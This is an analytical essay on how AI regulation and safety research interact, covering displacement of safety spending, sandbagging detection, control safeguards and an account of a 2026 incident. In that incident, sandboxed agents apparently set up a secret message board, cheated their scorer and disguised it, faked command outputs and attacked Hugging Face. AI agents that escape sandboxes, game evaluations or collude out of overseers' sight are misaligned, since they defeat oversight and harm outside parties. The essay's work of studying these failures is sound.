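In a comment on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah made a prediction that also turned out to support Holtman. He expected governments to demand that AI systems have some loosely defined property, such as fairness, and that researchers would then need ways to train a system to have that property and keep it in new situations. His example was making sure that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

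Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026). A company can do much of this with an on-screen notice, which requires no alignment research.

Holtman's argument is weaker on whether a law will work. An auditor can check a scanner's paperwork because engineers know how to test whether a scanner works. If nobody has a valid test for deception, an auditor can confirm only that the company ran an invalid one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that use different methods. Holtman's audits mostly check the developer's own tests, and such audits can't be better than the tests they check.

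Daniel Filan, another reader of the post, objected that Critch seemed to assume demands for regulation would be good. Regulators may know little about an activity or want to stop its legitimate forms too. Established companies may capture their regulator, so that the rules are lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. Research that makes such demands easier to meet could do harm. But Filan thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help with existential safety, since almost everybody wants humanity to survive.

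Critch agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands, but he valued even imperfect privacy laws because they start governments deciding what AI systems may do with information about people. He expected that process to lead to limits on deception and manipulation. If he is right, a privacy law that now has only a label in common with safety research could later become a complement to it.

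The American state laws partly match Filan's worry about capture. They are lenient towards the leading companies, because they largely require what those companies were already doing. But most of the duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the laws aren't strict towards newcomers.

### What compliance has produced so far

It is hard to tell how much safety work the laws have added. According to SB 53, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Legislators acted because some developers' reports were inconsistent or inadequate, so the law's main effect may be on the less careful companies. It is also hard to tell how much outside testing the laws have added, because companies were using outside testers before any law required it.

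Olson's count of safety staff doesn't settle the question either, because it can't show whether the law has brought in new people or given existing researchers more paperwork.

The EU regulator can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

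In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This is a small example of the process Critch described, since companies now had to answer questions about a problem that researchers had been measuring.

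The regulator may lack the staff to check the answers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is two to seven people per company if there are 5 to 15 companies, while the four companies in Olson's count average 93 safety staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

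An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. Better verification methods would strongly complement compliance, because companies already have to make these claims and a small team could then check more of them.

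### Whether a legal minimum becomes a ceiling

Compliance could reduce safety work if careful companies do only what the law requires. Suppose three companies voluntarily do 9, 6 and 2 units of safety work, and a new law requires at least 5. If the first two carry on as before, the total rises from 17 units to 20. If all three do only the minimum, it falls to 15. Even then, the law could prevent a catastrophe if the danger comes mainly from the least careful company, which has gone from 2 units to 5. But it would do harm if the 4 units cut by the most careful company included research that nobody else does.

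New York's law is an example of how one minimum standard can weaken another. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). It would also have required companies to describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

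The final text has neither requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. However, New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents.

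Federal policy could hold standards down more directly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). States with stricter rules than that standard would risk a federal challenge.

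Both state laws also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken its own framework, and so the law, but it would have complied if it had promised and run only five. The incentive is weak in New York, where the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company with the full set of duties. A company that weakens its framework must also publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which may embarrass it.

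Developers are less likely to treat the EU code as a limit on their safety work because its minimum requirements rise with the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a minimum standard that may influence expectations around the world. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already uses it as a standard, comparing eight developers, three of them Chinese, with the code's requirements.

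A rising minimum might discourage companies from looking for expensive new tests or publishing the ones they find, because a company that publishes a test may have to keep using it even if it later wants to save money. Researchers outside the companies don't pay to run the tests, so they don't have this reason to hold back. If companies respond this way, the code makes outside researchers more valuable, because company researchers become less likely to make the same discoveries.

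### From a legal duty to an unsolved problem

A legal requirement can create demand for research that nobody has finished. For example, the code requires companies to test models with elicitation methods (ways of drawing out a model's full abilities) that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model and the risk of sandbagging.

Unintentional underestimates of a model's abilities are fairly easy to guard against. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that developers can improve a trained model's performance in many ways, from careful prompts to outside tools, so a test without them may miss what the model can do. Allowing more attempts also helps, since a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation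 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that tests of knowledge about biological and similar weapons have used five attempts, so companies can meet this part of the duty with existing methods.

Sandbagging is harder, because a model may hold back on every attempt. One remedy is to train the model on the task and reward good answers, but training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that never gives its best answer is never rewarded for it. The same unsolved problem of guaranteeing exploration also limits debate.

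Researchers can also build a detector and test it on models they deliberately trained to sandbag. Suppose it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of honest models. If there is a 5% chance that a new model is sandbagging, that chance falls to 0.6% once the model passes. But models that learned to sandbag on their own may hide it better. If the detector catches only 30% of those, a pass lowers the chance only to 3.9%.

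The developer could comply with the code in either case, as long as nobody had a better detector. It would also have to allow a safety margin for abilities its tests had missed. But until researchers can measure how well detectors work on models that nobody trained to sandbag, neither the developer nor the AI Office can show whether that margin is large enough.

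## Whether safety work displaces work that others would have done

A careful company may cut its safety work back to the legal minimum once a law sets one. Community work can have a similar effect. If a charity gives an AI company a good filter for dangerous requests, the company may stop having its own engineers work on one. The test for substitutes and complements doesn't account for this response, because V_x is the value of one more unit of community work while outside work stays fixed.

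Displacement is the amount by which others cut their own work because the community has done some of it. If they cut d units for each unit of community work, and V_y is the marginal value of their work, then:

Total effect of one more unit = V_x − d × V_y

For perfect substitutes, V_x and V_y are equal, so with d = 0.7 only 30% of the value remains. But d can also be negative. If each unit of community work draws in half a unit from others, d is −0.5 and the total effect is 1.5 times V_x.

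Displacement removes less value when the lost work would have been of little use against catastrophe. If the relevance factor is s, then V_y = s × V_x, and the share of the value that remains is 1 − d × s. When d = 0.7, displacement removes only 14% of the value if s = 0.2, and none if s = 0.

When the two kinds of work are complements, the damage from displacement depends on which kind is scarce. In the earlier CES formula at r = −1, with 100 units of community work and 900 of outside work, a d of 0.7 reduces the value of additional community work by less than 1%. With 900 units of community work and 100 of outside work, even a d of 0.02 makes the total effect of adding community work negative. For example, a charity that trained hundreds of test designers would do harm if an agency responded by letting a few of its scarce inspectors go.

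### What a company would have paid for anyway

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, argues in effect that d is close to 1 for safety work that companies find commercially useful. Such work improves a company's brand and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. In the post's model, a company funds safety until the last dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making AI more capable, so commercially useful work up to that level would happen anyway.

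Say a company wants 100 units of work on jailbreaks. If a charity does 30 of them, the company pays for the other 70, so the total is still 100 and the charity has only saved the company money. If the charity does 120 units, the company pays for none, and the charity has added 20 to the total.

The general version needs a second function, B(x, y), for the company's commercial benefit. The company chooses y so that B_y, its gain from one more unit of its own work, equals what the money could earn elsewhere. When x changes, y has to change enough to keep B_y at that level, which gives:

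d = B_xy ÷ B_yy

With diminishing returns, B_yy is negative, so d is positive if community work is a commercial substitute for the company's own work and negative if it is a commercial complement. If they are perfect substitutes, the two derivatives are equal and d is 1.

Because B measures commercial benefit and V measures safety, the same work can be a complement in one and a substitute in the other. A public test for deception makes a company's engineers more useful if they fix the faults it finds. But a company that wanted a test only to reassure customers might use the free one and close the team that was building its own.

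The post applies the same reasoning to jobs, arguing that someone who trains a company's models to avoid harmful actions has roughly zero impact because the company would have hired somebody else. The impact may even be slightly negative if an equally good replacement would have cost more, since the company will probably spend most of the savings on racing ahead. If each unit of displaced work frees money that causes h units of harm, the total effect is V_x − d × (V_y + h). For perfect substitutes, any harm makes the total negative at d = 1, but at d = 0.7 the harm has to exceed 43% of V_y.

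Research that the community publishes saves money for every company that uses it. The post's author doesn't think this matters much, because companies' safety budgets are small. The author adds that saving a company money is good if the company really puts humanity first.

According to the post, safety jobs at AI companies may still be useful. Staff who worry about extinction may do the work better than their replacements, who might chase high scores on visible measures and cover up problems in a way that produces deceptive models. Some companies may also fund existential safety for its own sake. The author thinks this kind of displacement hasn't wasted much of the community's money so far, possibly because companies used to have little commercial reason to do relevant work.

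The model assumes that a company can buy as much safety work as it wants. If the company wants 100 units of work on jailbreaks but can find staff for only 60, it can accept 30 from a charity without cutting its own work, so d is zero. Companies are most likely to cut back on work that any good engineer can do.

### Failures that raise the alarm

The post's other argument is about what it calls the risk awareness equilibrium. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more worried about AI, so they put more effort into safety. As that effort reduces visible failures, people worry less and the effort falls again. The post compares this to a thermostat, because effort settles at the level that seems adequate given the failures people have seen. AI systems may be much less safe than they seem, for example if they are only pretending to be well behaved.

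Work that prevents visible failures also prevents the alarm that would have led others to do more. This can happen even when the safety community's work initially adds to what others do. If a charity persuades a company to do more monitoring than it otherwise would have, and the monitoring prevents an embarrassing incident, the company and its regulators may later do less than they would have done after the incident.

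Here d can be larger than 1. Suppose 20 units of community work lower the chance of a serious incident next year from 40% to 30%, and an incident would have led companies and governments to do another 500 units. The community's work then displaces an expected 50 units of other work, so d is 2.5. If the work prompted by an incident has a relevance factor of 0.2, half the value of the community's work remains. At 0.4 none remains, and above that the community's work has a negative net value. This calculation leaves out the damage that the incident itself would have caused, which could outweigh everything else.

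Some work avoids both kinds of displacement. The post's examples are ambitious alignment research that may help only with much more capable systems, and research on how countries could verify a treaty on AI. Companies have little commercial reason to do either, and neither prevents the failures that would alarm people. Demonstrating that a model is misaligned may even make d negative, by worrying people before anything has gone wrong outside the laboratory. But it may also lead a company to fix the problem early, which could prevent a more alarming incident.

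The post also recommends policy advocacy, though technology companies will probably spend more on lobbying if the community does. The author expects this to cancel out only part of the gain, because the companies have to pay for the lobbying, the public distrusts them, and their extra spending has diminishing returns too. Advocates who have a plan ready when an incident happens may also have a lot of influence. The author suspects the world would be better prepared for pandemics if well-funded groups had lobbied for preparedness before Covid-19.

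### The break-in at Hugging Face

The post's main example of an alarm is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, each in a separate sandbox meant to keep it away from other systems. Some agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face together.

Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July, an agent set up an unsanctioned message board after deciding it couldn't solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on it, and they soon found a way to cheat that worked on every task. But they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer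 would fail them if their cheating was obvious, so they worked together for days to make it look legitimate.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the output of their own commands, though only as trials that were easy to notice. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

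OpenAI later disclosed that, even before the break-in, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The post attributes the break-in to safety work that hadn't kept up with the models. The target level of safety effort should rise as AI becomes more capable and harder to align, and the author thinks OpenAI's effort had fallen below it.

### Whether safety spending rose afterwards

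The clearest figure comes from *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. The company says it won't pass this on to customers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Dai would expect leaders to respond in roughly this way to a problem they understand.

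According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the monitoring had spread by 18 November to most internal and external uses of OpenAI's models, including every internal use that involved tools.

These changes followed the break-in, but other things may have caused them. According to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI said that its August measures weren't a direct response to the break-in, and that Astra's hacking abilities and the general pace of AI progress had partly prompted them. If OpenAI would have paid for the monitoring anyway because of Astra, an outsider who had prevented the break-in would have displaced much less safety work than the post suggests.

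The evidence is also mostly about one company. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. The total cost of a 20% surcharge depends on how much computing it applies to. If the system covered a quarter of a company's computing, it would add 5% to the whole computing bill.

The value of extra effort also depends on where it goes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If it had kept its first view, it might have strengthened its networks and left its training methods alone. Working out why an incident happened can therefore raise the relevance factor of the work others do in response.

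### Whether to let failures happen

If visible failures bring in so much effort, it might seem better not to prevent them. To examine this, the post divides AI progress into three phases. In the first, AI systems couldn't take over the world even without special safeguards. In the second, only safeguards stop them. In the third, nothing can stop them, so they have to be aligned already.

The safeguards in question are AI control methods, such as having one model monitor another. Ideally, the author would have companies leave these off in the first phase, so that failures stay visible, and switch them on in the second. Until then, researchers could develop control methods in secret. Work on aligning current models also prevents warnings, and the author doubts that it will help much in the third phase. But the author thinks preventing warnings will do only slight harm, because without that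 work, smaller failures might have come earlier and led companies to prevent the larger ones anyway.

The advice on control depends on knowing which phase we are in, and the author admits that we may be very uncertain about this. Turning on safeguards a year late is also worse than turning them on a year early, because the company may lose control of its models rather than just lose some warnings. A company also needs practice at running safeguards before it depends on them. The idea that prevention removes warnings still helps in judging how much a project adds, but it is a poor reason to withhold protection.

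Some safeguards make failures more visible. A monitor that records what agents do creates evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. METR's investigators could describe the agents' motives because OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning and shared about 1,300 transcripts. If a safeguard prevents a disaster and the company publishes how close the disaster came, the report could raise as much alarm as a small disaster would.

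### Trading safety against usefulness

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives another account of how developers choose safety measures. Making an AI system safer usually makes it slower, more expensive or less helpful, and a developer will accept only a limited amount of this, which Redwood calls the developer's safety budget. Somebody who wants more safety can invent techniques that provide more of it within the same budget, or persuade the developer to increase the budget.

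Whether a better technique displaces other work depends on how the developer uses the speed it regains. For example, a developer might accept a 10% slowdown from five safety measures that each slow it by 2%. A researcher might then halve the slowdown from each measure.

| Developer's rule | Measures in use afterwards | Speed given up |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the same budget | 10 | 10% |
| Split the difference | 7 | 7% |
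| Keep the same level of safety | 5 | 5% |

In the top row, safety work displaces nothing, and all of the saving goes toward more safety. In the bottom row, all of the saving goes toward more speed, which is how the post's thermostat would respond if people already thought five measures were enough.

Redwood describes two situations in which developers get the most safety they can for each unit of usefulness they give up. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety community's values and beliefs but is under pressure, perhaps from a less careful rival a year behind. If a safety technique came to require a smaller loss of usefulness, this developer would probably give up part of the difference for more safety. In the second, a developer cares less about catastrophe but makes concessions to people who care more, such as valuable employees who might quit. If it accepts losses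 of usefulness up to a fixed total and those people choose the measures, it follows the rule in the top row, and techniques that reduce usefulness less displace nothing.

The two accounts also disagree about how companies would use money that safety work saves them. The equilibrium post predicts that they would spend most of it on racing. Redwood argues that a reasonable developer with diminishing returns to its own progress will spend more on safety when anything, even capabilities research, makes it more powerful. If that is right, the saved money does some good. Redwood thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to other companies.

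Redwood's model doesn't hold when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then does whatever satisfies them with the least effort. Displacement seems most likely in this case. If a regulator wants to see a risk assessment and a charity supplies a presentable one, the developer may cancel its own, better one. A technique that the regulator can't recognise as an improvement wouldn't displace any work, but the developer might never use it.

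For this reason Redwood favours techniques that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying to use them well. It has been enthusiastic about AI control partly because outsiders can check control more reliably than alignment. The equilibrium post would have companies wait before using the same methods. One reason not to wait, given by a Redwood reader, is that even moderate hacking skills make an agent inside a company much more likely to escape or run without permission. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this claim.

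### What economists have measured

Nobody has measured d for AI safety, but economists have spent decades studying the similar question of whether companies do less research when governments pay for more. David, Hall and Toole reviewed 35 years of statistical work in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (1999). A simple count of about thirty studies leaned towards public money attracting private money, but they called the findings "ambivalent" and declined to treat the count as conclusive.

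The reviewers' main complaint was that hardly any of the studies resembled an experiment. Governments choose which industries and companies to support, and whatever makes a company attractive to a government may also make it spend more of its own money on research. The reviewers also warned that displacement may not show up in spending figures. If public money drives up researchers' salaries by 10%, a company that spends the same amount as before gets about 9% less research.

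Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) avoided the first problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*. National defence research budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, which have little to do with the prospects of most industries. When a budget grows, aerospace gains far more than textiles. The economists therefore predicted each industry's public funding from the national defence budget and the industry's usual share of it, and used only those predicted changes to estimate the effect on private research a year later. Their data covered 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and they ran similar tests on French companies.

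A 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5% to 6%. For American aerospace in 2002, this implies that about $3.03 billion of public defence research led to $1.95 billion of private research, so d was about −0.64. The industry-level estimate for France was lower, at about 3.5% for each 10% increase.

Moretti and colleagues also checked whether companies were simply responding to the prospect of more military orders. If so, military spending on wages and non-research purchases should also have predicted private research, but it didn't. The economists still couldn't entirely rule out that expected demand played a part.

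Public money might attract private money in three ways. It can pay for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects, produce knowledge that other companies build on, and help companies that have trouble borrowing. The first two could apply to AI safety. For instance, if the AI safety community paid for a shared set of realistic tests, a company might find it worthwhile to develop safeguards that it previously couldn't evaluate. The third is less relevant to companies that can already raise billions of dollars.

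Moretti and colleagues also explain that public money displaces private research when the supply of specialists is fixed. If only 1,000 people can do some kind of safety research and a charity hires ten of them, everyone else has ten fewer. Then d is 1, even if companies' budgets go up. The safety community can avoid this by training new researchers rather than competing for existing ones.

The estimate may not apply well to AI for two other reasons. In these studies the government mostly paid companies to do research, whereas a charity usually gives them research that others have finished, which can more easily replace their own. The studies also counted all private research as equally good. An AI company that receives useful safety research might spend an extra $0.64 on its own research for every dollar the charity spent, but use it to make models more capable. An economist would record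 that as public money attracting private money, even though it could make the world less safe.

Donations can displace one another as well. Suppose a large funder decides that a safety organisation should have $2 million, and makes up the difference between that and what it raises elsewhere. A small donor's $10,000 then lowers the large funder's grant by $10,000, and the organisation is no better off. But the large funder will probably give the money to another safety project, so the donation keeps most of its value. If the donation instead replaces an AI company's own spending on safety, the company can use the $10,000 it saves to train a larger model.
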